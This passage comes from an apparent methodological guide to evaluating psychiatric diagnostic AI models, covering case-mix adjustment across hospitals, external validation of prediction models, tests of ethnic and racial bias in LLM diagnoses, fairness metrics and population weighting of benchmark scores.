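Centre 3: (6 × 85.6 + 7 × 77.2 + 50 × 75.1 + 15 × 44.9) / 78 = 70.3%.

The figure for Dali covers the 78 patients whose diagnosis appears in the table. If accuracy on the other 22 were between 44.9% and 85.6%, the expected score for all 100 would be about 65% to 74%.

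Dali's expected score would be more than five points below Beijing's, even though the calculation assumes that region and ethnic group have no effect. The entire shortfall comes from the 15 patients with childhood-onset disorders. Without them, Dali's expected score would be 76.3%, the highest of the three. Someone who saw only the hospital averages could easily conclude that the model performed poorly for Bai patients or on records from a remote region.

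Beijing and Wuhu, by contrast, would have almost the same score, even though Beijing had 20 patients with schizophrenia and Wuhu had 45. GPT-4.0 was about equally accurate on schizophrenia and mood disorders, so having more of one and fewer of the other hardly changes the average. Case mix affects a score only when accuracy differs between the kinds of patient whose proportions vary by hospital.

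These figures illustrate the effect of case mix and do not predict actual PsychBench scores. GPT-4 averaged only 56.06% on PsychBench, which uses a different scoring rule and has a long list of subtypes to choose from. Giving half marks for partly correct answers, roughly as PsychBench does, raises all three expected scores but still leaves Dali about six points behind Beijing.

The calculation also treats all mood disorders as equally hard, which they probably are not. Wang and colleagues found that most errors about the course of an illness involved confusing a first depressive episode with recurrent depression. The mix of these two diagnoses differs between the hospitals, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller.

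The ages of Dali's patients would probably lower its score too. In the six-centre study, GPT-4.0 was right for 61.0% of patients under 18 and 74.2% of adults, and about a quarter of the Dali patients are 15 or younger. But the age effect can't simply be added to the diagnosis effect, because many of the youngest patients are probably the ones with childhood-onset disorders.

Even the ranking of models can depend on case mix. Over all patients in the six-centre study, GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model, slightly outperformed GPT-3.5 (69.3% against 68.8%). GPT-3.5 did better among adolescents (59.3% against 53.7%), while GLM-4-Plus did better among people aged 60 or over (79.5% against 74.3%). A children's hospital and a hospital for older people could therefore compare these two models fairly and choose different ones.

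### Adjusting the scores

The simplest adjustment compares each hospital's score with the score expected from its case mix. Suppose a model is right for 76% of the 100 Beijing patients and 64% of the 78 Dali patients. Case mix would explain about 5 points of the 12-point gap if the borrowed accuracies are right. The remaining 7 points have a margin of error of about 14 points, so they could be due to chance, and it is too early to look for cultural explanations.

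This method needs accuracies from a larger outside study. Developers who lack one can use direct standardisation instead, which gives every hospital the same imaginary case mix:

adjusted score = sum over diagnoses of (share in the common mix × the hospital's score for that diagnosis).

Scores can be compared between hospitals only for diagnoses that every hospital has. In PsychBench, these are schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, single depressive episodes and recurrent depression. Dali has no patients coded as having a manic episode, so a model's performance on such patients there can't be measured. The comparison must leave out patients with manic episodes, alcohol-related disorders or childhood-onset disorders.

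Adjustment also makes the scores less precise. Dali has 57 patients with the four shared diagnoses. If their marks vary as widely as GPT-4's (a standard deviation of 40 points), the unadjusted average has a margin of error of about 10 points. Giving each diagnosis a quarter of the weight raises the margin to about 13, because half of the adjusted score depends on the 7 patients with schizophrenia and the 6 with bipolar disorder.

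With more hospitals and patients, developers can fit a regression model that estimates each hospital's effect together with the effects of diagnosis, age and severity. Adjusting for diagnosis can mislead if the hospital's own doctors made the diagnoses. If one hospital tends to label psychotic depression as schizophrenia, the adjustment treats that habit as a difference between patients. A severity rating made in the same way at every hospital is safer.

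Developers who want to know how the model will work in practice should not adjust scores for the length or completeness of the notes, because a hospital that writes short or incomplete notes will keep writing them after it buys the system. They could adjust for these factors in a separate analysis to find out whether poor notes explain a low score.

For step 4, developers subtract the variance that chance would produce from the variance they observe:

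τ² ≈ s² − average squared standard error,

where s is the standard deviation of the hospitals' scores and τ that of their true averages. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. For the scores of 50, 55 and 60 that illustrated the prediction interval, s² is 25. With 100 cases per hospital and marks as varied as GPT-4's, the squared standard error is 16. That leaves 9, so the estimated standard deviation between hospitals is 3 points. But with only three hospitals, the 95% interval for τ runs from zero to about 31 points. The data are compatible both with identical hospitals and with enormous differences between them.

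### Six centres with no significant difference

The six-centre study is the best available evidence on how a general LLM's scores vary between Chinese psychiatric hospitals. Its 9,923 records date from July 2017 to July 2024. The researchers gave each model the psychiatrists' admission notes and asked for the most likely diagnosis in a one-sentence Chinese prompt. GPT-4.0 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly for 71.7% of patients, was partly right for 16.3% and wrong for 12.0%.

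Then the researchers compared the centres with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results and checks whether those from some centres tend to be higher. They found no significant difference for GPT-4.0 (P = .52), GPT-3.5 (P = .47) or GLM-4-Plus (P = .61). A P value of .52 means that if the centres were identical, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

The researchers say the centres differed in their documentation habits, patients and narrative styles, and suggest that the models performed steadily because they relied on core symptoms instead of local conventions. If so, they conclude, hospitals may be able to use such tools without retraining or adjusting them locally, which would save a great deal of work.

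The study is large, so its finding of no significant difference is stronger evidence of similarity between centres than such a finding usually is. If the centres contributed similar numbers of records, each centre's accuracy has a standard error of only about 1.1 points, and the result is compatible with a standard deviation between true centre averages of zero to about 2 points. In the earlier PsychBench example, a correlation of 0.02 implied a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so clustering may reduce the information in the sample less than that example suggested, at least for records like these.

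However, several features of the study may have made the centres look more alike than they are. One is that the researchers excluded 2,896 incomplete or unclear records without reporting how many came from each centre. Suppose a model is right for 72% of clear cases and 40% of unclear ones at each of two hospitals. If one hospital excludes 10% of its records as unclear and the other excludes 35%, the model will score 72% at both. With every patient included, it would score about 69% at the first and 61% at the second.

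The notes on the psychiatric examination were also unusually uniform, because all six centres used a standardised format covering appearance, mood, thinking, cognition and insight. This weakens the argument that the models coped with different styles of documentation. The histories may well have varied in style, but the study cannot show how the models would do at a hospital where doctors write the examination as a few unstructured lines.

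The drug names left in the notes could also have made the hospitals' scores more similar. If one hospital's notes describe symptoms poorly but mention that a patient takes lithium, a model can still guess bipolar disorder. Repeating the comparison without the drug names would show whether the models interpret symptoms equally well across hospitals.

The similarity of the centres' scores is also slightly surprising. GPT-4.0's accuracy was 13 points lower for adolescents than for adults, so if one centre's share of adolescents is ten percentage points higher than another's, it should score about 1.3 points lower, all else being equal. Differences in diagnosis should add to the spread. Either the six centres had similar patients, or their differences cancelled out. The Kruskal-Wallis test does not adjust for case mix, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

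More importantly, equal averages can hide large differences between patient groups within every hospital. If all six centres had the same mix of ages, each would score about 72% and the test would find no difference between them, even if GPT-4.0 were right for 61% of adolescents and 79% of people aged 60 or over at each. A clinic for adolescents that bought the system because of the 72% average could expect accuracy closer to 61%.

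The same could be true of ethnic groups or of rich and poor patients, but the study cannot show it. The researchers report no ethnic data and had no information on education, employment, income, or whether patients lived in urban or rural areas. They acknowledge that without this information they could not check whether the models treated social groups fairly, and they call for further tests in hospitals with other languages and cultures.

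The results support the limited conclusion that, at specialist psychiatric centres with complete and standardised notes, the choice of hospital probably made little difference to the overall accuracy of these three models. All three are now old, and stronger models may have different weaknesses.

A hospital should test a system locally even if the system needs no local retraining. Testing takes much less work than retraining. With 200 randomly chosen records, the hospital could estimate the system's accuracy on its own patients to within about six percentage points. The sample should include incomplete records, since the system will have to handle those too.

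### Trained models at new hospitals

The record of models trained on psychiatric data is much less reassuring, and most have never been externally validated. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a review of passive sensing, which infers people's mental state from data such as their phone's movements. Only 2% of the studies in the review included external validation.

Liang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, used the records of 477 inpatients with schizophrenia at one hospital in Liaoning, China. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on patients from the same hospital who were not used in training, which does not show how well it would perform at other hospitals. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does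 not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Another hospital might not be able to run the model, because the model needs nurses to rate each patient weekly on a 39-item scale. Even if it worked equally well there, its warnings could be much less useful if fewer patients harmed themselves. A third of the patients in the sample had harmed themselves during their stay. At the sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 78% that Liang and colleagues report, about 66% of the patients flagged in such a group would be true cases, compared with about 17% on a ward where 5% of patients harm themselves.

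A South Korean model performed much worse in an external test than at the hospital where it was trained. In *Psychosis Relapse Prediction Leveraging Electronic Health Records Data and Natural Language Processing*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which patients with psychosis would return to hospital or the emergency department within a year. They trained the model on 330 patients at one university hospital, 62 of whom relapsed. The basic version used only coded data such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and a second version added topics from nurses' notes. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.784 and 0.798 at the first hospital, but 0.468 and 0.616 at another hospital with 4,391 patients.

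The first hospital's database contained only psychiatric patients whom specialists had diagnosed with the help of assessment scales. The second hospital's database was not selected this way, and Lee and colleagues think this was the main problem. Its patients were also older, and only 4.6% relapsed, compared with 18.8% at the first hospital. The lower relapse rate alone should not reduce the AUROC, which compares patients who relapsed with those who did not, regardless of how many are in each group. But it makes accuracy misleading. The version with nurses' notes was right for 83.2% of patients at the second hospital, but a program that always predicted no relapse would have been right for 95.4%.

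The team could not test the best version of the model, which had an AUROC of 0.946, at the second hospital. That version required psychological test reports, which were not available there, and admission notes, which the team could not separate by department.

A model trained on data from several sites may still fail at a new one. The best-known evidence is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud et al., 2024), which used data from several clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted patients' outcomes accurately within the trial they were trained on, but did no better than chance in other trials. Training on all but one of the trials combined did not improve predictions for the trial left out.

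One possible reason is that the models had too many variables to learn from. *T107. WHY VALIDATION MATTERS* (Chekroud, 2018) describes an earlier version of this kind of test, which used 125 measurements per patient, including blood and urine tests, for 1,511 patients in five trials. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on only 384 patients made predictions that held up on new data if it used 33 informative variables. When the researchers added many uninformative variables, the predictions did not hold up even with 1,414 training patients. With more variables, a model has more chances to find patterns that exist only in its training data, which raise its score on that data but do not help it make predictions for patients elsewhere.

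Newer results show that some predictions do carry over. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on each of two trials with very different patients, then tested them on the other trial. The American trial, CATIE, had 594 people with long-standing schizophrenia and an average age of 41. The European trial, EUFEST, had 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, with an average age of 26.

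The table lists their results for predicting remission after three months alongside those of the Korean relapse model. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the remitting patients a model classifies correctly and the non-remitting patients it classifies correctly, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Model | Measure | In the original setting | In the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
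| Korean relapse model, coded data | AUROC | 0.784 | 0.468 |
| Korean relapse model, with nurses' notes | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.616 |
| Remission model trained on CATIE | Balanced accuracy | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Remission model trained on EUFEST | Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 65.7% |

The remission models clearly beat chance in a new population, though not by enough for a doctor to rely on them alone. They did worse at predicting how much a patient will improve, which matters most when choosing a drug. Even within the trials used for training, the correlation between predicted and actual percentage improvement was only 0.15 for CATIE and 0.23 for EUFEST. Performance also differed by sex, ethnic group and drug.

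Coutts and colleagues also kept seven CATIE sites out of training. The remission model reached a balanced accuracy of 72.6% on these sites, compared with 63.5% in the European trial. The seven sites followed the same protocol and recruited the same kind of patient as the other CATIE sites. Leaving out one hospital at a time therefore gives an optimistic estimate of accuracy elsewhere if all the hospitals belong to one project or organisation.

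The same caution applies to a London model that predicts who will develop a psychotic or bipolar disorder within six years. It was developed on the records of 127,868 patients of one mental health trust. The model was trained on four boroughs and tested on a fifth, and this was repeated until each of the five had been the test borough. The average C-index, the equivalent of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.80 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.81), and the predicted risks were close to the observed ones. This is much better than the Korean model's result, and the boroughs presumably differ in their residents. But a single trust serves all five, so the test does not measure how the model would do with another trust's record system and clinical habits.

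Some multi-site studies never test their models on a site left out of training. For *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (2026), He, Kirdun and colleagues collected recordings of 453 patients from ten sites in ten countries. They trained models to predict clinicians' ratings of eight symptoms, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the sound of the voice. They divided the patients within each language, using 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. No patient appeared in more than one part, which prevented the models from recognising individual voices, but every language in the test also appeared in training. The test therefore shows how the models perform on new patients from sites included in the training data.

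For most symptoms, the typical error was between about 0.9 and 1.5 points. These figures are probably too low, because the team used the test patients' results to choose the final model for each symptom.

Errors were consistently larger for French and Chinese speakers. Language could be the reason, but so could case mix. Errors grew with the severity of most symptoms, and the French patients had an average delusion rating of 4.3, compared with 1.9 for the Dutch and Spanish patients. With only 16 French patients, the French test group must also have been very small, at about two people. Comparing patients with equally severe symptoms would help to separate the effects of language and severity, but would need far more patients per site.

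He and colleagues did not have data on race or ethnicity. They argue that the wide range of countries and languages reduces the risk that their findings hold in only one culture. Variety among the training sites may well help, but only a test at an unfamiliar site can show whether it has helped. The team ran a small test of this kind on five new patients, three of whom spoke Catalan, a language absent from the training data. Most of the errors were similar to those in the main test, but the model that rates hallucinations failed. It gave all five patients ratings between 0.9 and 1.5, near the bottom of the scale, while clinicians had rated them between 3 and 5.

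## Comparing scores between ethnic groups

Developers can compare a model's performance between ethnic groups in two ways. In an identity-change test, they give the model the same case several times, changing only the patient's name or stated ethnic group, so any systematic difference in its answers is caused by that change. In a real-patient comparison, they give the model records of actual patients from different groups. Those scores also depend on how patients described their symptoms, what clinicians wrote down and how accurate the reference answers are.

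A model can pass the identity-change test and still do much worse for one group. Suppose a model diagnoses psychosis if a record mentions hearing voices, and not otherwise. Clinicians recorded the voices for 90 of 100 Han patients with psychosis, but for only 60 of 100 Yi patients with psychosis, many of whom spoke through a relative who didn't mention the voices. Changing the names in these records doesn't change the model's answers, but the model detects psychosis in 90% of the Han patients and only 60% of the Yi patients.

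ClinicalBERT, an older language model for medical text, showed a similar pattern. According to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Xie and colleagues found little bias in the model itself, but its results differed between demographic groups on real-world data.

Problems found by the two tests also need different fixes. If answers change with the patient's name, the fault is in the model or the prompt, and removing the ethnic label may help. If a gap appears only among real patients, developers should first check the records and the reference answers.

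### When only the identity changes

In *Implicit Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Biases in Large Language Models*, Pendse, Jain and colleagues (2026) altered names, pronouns and descriptions in 97 DSM-5 training cases to suggest 39 demographic groups, without changing the symptoms. They tested six LLMs and examined the most accurate, GPT-4o, more closely. GPT-4o gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, and its accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity.

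GPT-4o also added diagnoses outside the reference answer in 70.3% of cases, which the accuracy scores did not capture. It diagnosed cultural bereavement and antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour, and it used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men. "Only" may overstate the pattern, which readers cannot judge without the counts. If four fifths of the case versions described patients of colour, a diagnosis assigned at random five times would go only to patients of colour about a third of the time.

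Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, tested four LLMs on treatment as well as diagnosis. Each model received ten cases in three versions: one left race out, one implied it through a name, and one stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist then compared the 120 answers. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatments when the case implied or stated the patient's race. For example, according to a news item on LVD Health Center's site, two models left out ADHD medication when the case stated race, and another suggested guardianship for Black patients with depression. Gemini showed the least bias and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3, the most.

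These examples are worrying, but the study design makes it impossible to tell how often race caused them. The 120 answers include only one for each combination of case, model and version. LLMs can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a model might have omitted a treatment even if the case had stayed the same. There was also no version with a white patient, so mentioning any race may have caused some of the changes.

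McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote clear cases of anorexia nervosa and ambiguous ones that could also suggest depression or another eating disorder. They then combined each case with 192 patient descriptions, which varied gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and urban or rural home. Ten LLM versions from five developers each gave a single diagnosis for each of the 1,152 resulting vignettes.

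On the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. On the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. Asian patients received a diagnosis of anorexia in 46.4% of cases, against 25.4% for white patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in white patients. (McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentages differ by a factor of 2.5.)

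The models diagnosed anorexia more often in male than in female patients, so they were not simply copying the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of affluent white girls. It is also unclear which groups they misdiagnosed. In the ambiguous text that McCalla and colleagues print, the patient is withdrawn, has little appetite and denies being preoccupied with food or weight. Depression seems a reasonable diagnosis, so the white and Asian patients may have received the worse diagnoses.

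The single-answer format probably enlarged the differences. At the low randomness setting that McCalla and colleagues used, a model almost always gives its most probable answer. If changing the patient's race moves depression from slightly less likely than anorexia to slightly more likely, the diagnosis changes nearly every time. Asking the model for a probability for each disorder would show how much its estimates had shifted.

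### A large test that found no difference

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports the opposite result in a related field. Pain, like psychiatric illness, has no objective marker, so doctors rely on what patients say and how they behave. In November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, six short emergency cases and 50 cases written by a clinician. The patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some prompts stated these details, while others only implied the patient's race through a name.

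None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 were equivalent to within one point throughout, and to within a quarter of a point in 237 of the 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases. The results for strong painkillers were less precise. The first part of the study, which used four small models and the six emergency cases, could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points.

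The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

This result does not contradict McCalla and colleagues, because the clinical facts largely determined the models' ratings in the pain study. In the first part of that study, the case explained 86% to 100% of the variation in each model's pain ratings. One small model gave the same rating to every patient with the same case, so it could not have shown a difference between groups. The clear cases of anorexia also produced no gap between groups. A model that relies on ethnic stereotypes when symptoms are uncertain may therefore pass a psychiatric benchmark made up of textbook cases.

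Ito and colleagues, cited in the review that describes ClinicalBERT, also found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial and ethnic groups. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and their racial categories are all American.

### Designing an identity-change test

Testers first need to know how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, which Young and Matthews call the noise floor. They cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions on a rerun. They also cite a study in which adding demographic descriptions to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of answers. Without a rerun of the unchanged questions, nobody can tell how much of that 20.3% is due to the descriptions.

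Suppose a tester changes "Han" to "Tibetan" in 300 records, and 36 diagnoses change. When the tester reruns the original records, 27 change, only nine fewer. The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes should go both ways about equally. If 30 of the 36 turn depression into schizophrenia and only six do the reverse, the model is treating Tibetan patients differently.

Testers also need several names for each group, because a name can suggest age, class or region as well as race. Young and Matthews traced one apparent pattern in their first set of cases to a single name. In China, names would identify some groups better than others. A Tibetan name is usually easy to recognise, but many Bai and Hui people have names that could belong to a Han person. PsychBench's prompts have no field for ethnic group, but testers could add a line that states it. They would then have to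 remove details that contradict the new identity, such as a remark that the patient speaks Bai at home.

The number of different cases limits what a test can establish, however many times the models answer them. If identity makes no difference, each case is equally likely to favour either group. The chance that all six of six cases favour the same group is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%.

Young and Matthews compared seven identities with the White man, so the strictest threshold after correction was 5%/7, or about 0.7%. Their six emergency cases were too few to reach it, so their results depend mostly on the other 50. McCalla and colleagues used only three ambiguous texts, for which the smallest possible p-value is 25%. Model outputs varied strongly with identity on those texts, but three texts are too few to estimate how common this is across ambiguous cases in general.

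### Results from real patients

The best-known early evidence concerns models that predict suicide from health records. In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) concluded that such models may bring fewer benefits and more potential harms to Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race than to White, Hispanic and Asian patients. Because the models appeared to serve Hispanic and Asian patients better than other minority patients, a combined minority score would have blurred the gap.

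Coley gave one likely reason in an announcement by the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021). Developers usually train a model to perform as well as possible over the whole population, so the largest group has the most influence on the result. If 90% of the training patients are white, a slight improvement for them can outweigh much worse performance for a small group.

In 2024, Rai and colleagues reported that they could predict depression from the Facebook posts of white users but not from those of Black users. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* describes one of the differences, which is that frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in white people but not in Black people. Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in the language of Black people. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of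 depression?*, De Freitas (2024) replied that the setting could explain the result, because social media posts are public and people who face racism may keep signs of mental illness for private conversations. His objection is a reason to repeat the comparison with clinical interviews, where patients have more reason to speak openly.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) used transcripts of such interviews in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*. LLMs detected depression better than older neural networks did, particularly among Hispanic participants. But neither rewording the prompt nor giving the LLMs more examples effectively reduced the differences between ethnic groups. For the older networks, the best compromise came from training them to reduce the error for whichever group had the highest error.

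Zhu and colleagues used 555 interviews that came with diagnoses from a structured interview, and reported accuracy separately for white and non-white participants. The table shows their results for two disorders.

| Model | Anxiety, white | Anxiety, non-white | Depression, white | Depression, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65% | 56% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 48% | 78% | 73% |
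| GPT-4o Mini | 50% | 42% | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 71% | 71% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 69% | 56% | 84% | 81% |

Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no group did worse on every task, but across all five models and four diagnostic tasks, accuracy was lower for non-white participants in 13 of the 20 comparisons and higher in only three. These 13 results are not independent, because every model read the same interviews. If the roughly 123 non-white participants happened to include more difficult cases, all five models would score lower for that group.

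For GPT-5 Mini, the 13-point gap on anxiety has a 95% interval of about 3 to 23 points. DeepSeek's 15-point gap is the largest of the 20 compared, and its statistical significance is borderline after allowing for the number of comparisons. GPT-4.1 Mini had no gap on anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. These results justify a larger study, preferably one that analyzes Black, Asian and Hispanic participants separately.

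Even a huge dataset can contain few of the patients needed to compare ethnic groups. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used records of 755,322 visits to one American health system. The models detected a smaller share of the attempts by Black and Hispanic patients, and in some tests none of those by Black patients. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient with an attempt, and the specialist mental health data only twelve. The detection rate for one patient can only be 0% or 100%, and even with twelve, a model that detected six attempts would have a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 79%.

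Comparing scores between ethnic groups requires enough patients with the outcome in each group, and developers can increase that number by testing where the group is well represented. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* covers 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian, of whom 324 had attempted suicide. An earlier validation of one of the models it examines used a sample of 77,973 patients, with no American Indians reported.

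Gaps between ethnic groups can also be small on real patients. *AD-CARE* (2026) describes an LLM system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that performed consistently well for Asian, Black and white patients. Its performance generally differed less between these groups than that of the LLMs it was compared with. Dementia is a favourable case because laboratory tests and scans can support the diagnosis.

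### Which errors to compare

Accuracy alone can hide a serious difference between groups. In Sharma and colleagues' review of adolescent studies, 34 of the 88 papers reported only accuracy. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 have depression.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed patients the model detects | 160 | 100 |
| Depressed patients it misses | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
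| False alarms among the 800 others | 80 (10%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |

The model misses half of the depressed patients in group B and a fifth of those in group A. Its accuracy is the same in both groups because it raises fewer false alarms in group B, but that does not help the patients who go untreated.

Researchers often condense such figures into an equalised odds ratio, on which 1 means equal treatment. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of detecting depression from video, defines it as

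equalised odds ratio = the smaller of (lower detection rate / higher detection rate) and (lower false-alarm rate / higher false-alarm rate).

In the example, the two ratios are 50/80 = 0.63 and 2.5/10 = 0.25, so the result is 0.25. Josselyn and colleagues use the same name for the ratio of detection rates alone, which would be 0.63. Neither number shows which group is worse off, and the 0.25 comes from false alarms, where group B does better.

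A common rule of thumb accepts any ratio between two groups' rates of at least 0.8, but this can be too lenient. If a model detects 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.89 and the model passes, although it misses 10% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second. For rare errors the rule can be too strict, since false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.2% fail it. Developers should publish the rates themselves and give any ratio as an extra.

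When a model estimates the probability of a disorder, its estimates should be calibrated for every ethnic group. Among patients given a 30% chance of bipolar disorder, about 30% in each group should have it. If 30% of these Han patients but 45% of these Yi patients have it, the model understates the risk for the Yi patients, and a doctor who follows up only high scores will miss more Yi patients with the disorder. PsychBench requires a diagnosis code but no probability, so nobody can check calibration on its current tasks unless testers also ask the model for a probability.

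When a disorder is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model cannot perform equally on every measure in both groups. Suppose a model has the same error rates in both groups, missing 20% of patients with depression and wrongly flagging 10% of those without it. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B have depression, 67% of the patients it flags in group A have the disorder, compared with 47% in group B.

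Developers therefore have to decide which error matters most for the model's purpose. For a first screening that leads to a conversation with a doctor, missed cases are usually worse than false alarms. For a tool that could lead to compulsory treatment, false alarms deserve at least as much attention. Developers should decide before anyone sees the scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick the measure that makes the model look fair.

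### Estimating the gap

As in the earlier sampling plan, developers should calculate the gap within each hospital and average the gaps, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients from both groups. They can then allow for age and diagnosis by fitting

mark = hospital + diagnosis + a × age + c × group,

where group is 0 for Han patients and 1 for the minority, and c is the remaining gap in points. Age alone can create a gap. GPT-4.0 was about 13 points less accurate for adolescents than for adults in the study of six Chinese centres. If 50% of the minority patients and 20% of the Han patients were adolescents, the minority score would be about 4 points lower for that reason.

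Developers should report an interval for every gap, even a gap of zero. For the 38 Han and 62 minority patients in Dali, a gap of zero would have a 95% interval from about −16 to +16 points. To claim that two groups score about the same, developers should set a margin in advance, which is the largest gap they would accept, such as 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies within it. Young and Matthews checked their results against a margin of one point on the pain scale, using 90% intervals, which are the usual choice for this kind of test. But they added this check to the first part of their study after a review of the first draft, so they had not set the margin in advance.

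Testing many models, tasks and groups will produce some statistically significant gaps by chance. PsychBench has 16 models, five tasks and five named minorities, which makes 400 possible comparisons with the Han. At the 5% level, about 20 would be significant even if no real difference existed. It is best to choose one or two main comparisons before the test and to correct the rest for multiple testing.

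Young and Matthews used two corrections for multiple comparisons. The Holm procedure sorts the P values of m comparisons, tests the smallest against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, which suits a claim about a particular group. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the results counted as significant, which suits a search for problems to investigate further.

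### When adjustment hides the disadvantage

Adjusting scores makes ethnic groups comparable by removing the effect of other differences between them. If one of those differences is part of the disadvantage, the adjusted gap will understate it.

In the earlier example of unequal recording, clinicians noted low mood less often for depressed patients in group B. The model detected depression in 70% of them, compared with 79% of depressed patients in group A. If an analyst adjusts for whether the record mentions low mood, the gap disappears, because the model is right equally often for similar records. But the model still misses more of the depressed patients in group B.

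| Adjusting for | Useful for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Separating ethnic group from age | Poor results for young people, in a group with many of them |
| Diagnosis | Comparing patients with the same disorder | Misdiagnosis by the hospital's own doctors |
| Severity on arrival | Comparing equally ill patients | Barriers to care that let one group become sicker |
| Hospital | Comparing patients of the same doctors | Worse records at the hospitals where a minority is treated |
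| Content of the notes | Finding out why a gap exists | Clinicians who ask or write less about one group |

Diagnosis is the hardest of these factors to adjust for. If doctors misdiagnose depressed Black patients with schizophrenia, an analysis that adjusts for diagnosis compares them with people who really have schizophrenia. The adjustment would be more reliable if the diagnoses came from a panel that did not know the patients' ethnic group.

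The tone of the notes raises a similar difficulty. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* used the share of negative sentences in a patient's notes as a sign of clinician bias. This share was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, race and known risk factors. Black patients did not have more negative sentences in their notes than other groups, but they had a larger share of them. Adjusting for tone could therefore remove part of the effect of bias from a comparison of Black and white patients. But some negative sentences may accurately describe severe illness, in which case not adjusting for tone would exaggerate the bias.

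Which differences between patients to adjust for depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether the model treats similar records differently should adjust for almost everything in the records. A hospital that wants to know whether its Bai patients get worse answers than its Han patients needs the unadjusted gap, because it reflects the answers patients will actually receive. Publishing both the unadjusted and adjusted gaps, with the adjustments added one at a time, helps to locate the cause. If a gap of 12 points falls to 10 after adjusting for age, to 9 after adding diagnosis, and to 2 after adding the content of the notes, the hospital should start by examining how its clinicians interview Bai patients and write their notes.

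## Estimating a population score and wording the claim

If a benchmark oversamples minorities, developers have to weight its scores to estimate an average for the whole population. They multiply each group's score by the group's share of the target population, then add the results.

Suppose a model scores 60 for Han patients and 50 for minority patients. In PsychBench, 42.5% of the patients with a recorded ethnic group belong to minorities. The plain average in a sample with that mix would be

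0.575 × 60 + 0.425 × 50 = 55.8.

Minorities make up 8.9% of China's population, and weighting to that share gives

0.911 × 60 + 0.089 × 50 = 59.1.

If the target population has the same ethnic mix as the country, 59.1 is the better estimate. But it is so close to the Han score that it gives almost no information about how the model performs for minority patients. Suppose an update to the model raises the Han score from 60 to 62 and lowers the minority score from 50 to 30. The weighted score rises slightly, to 59.2, although the model has become much worse for minority patients. Developers should therefore always publish the group scores next to the weighted score.

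### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the overall score less precise, because some patients count for much more than others. In the 200 PsychBench cases with a recorded ethnic group, each Han patient would get a weight of 0.911/0.575 = 1.58 and each minority patient a weight of 0.089/0.425 = 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

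Weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 137, nearly a third less than the actual sample. If marks vary as widely as GPT-4's, the margin of error grows from 5.6 to 6.8 points, without allowing for clustering within hospitals. The separate scores for Han and minority patients need no weights, so they keep their full sample sizes.

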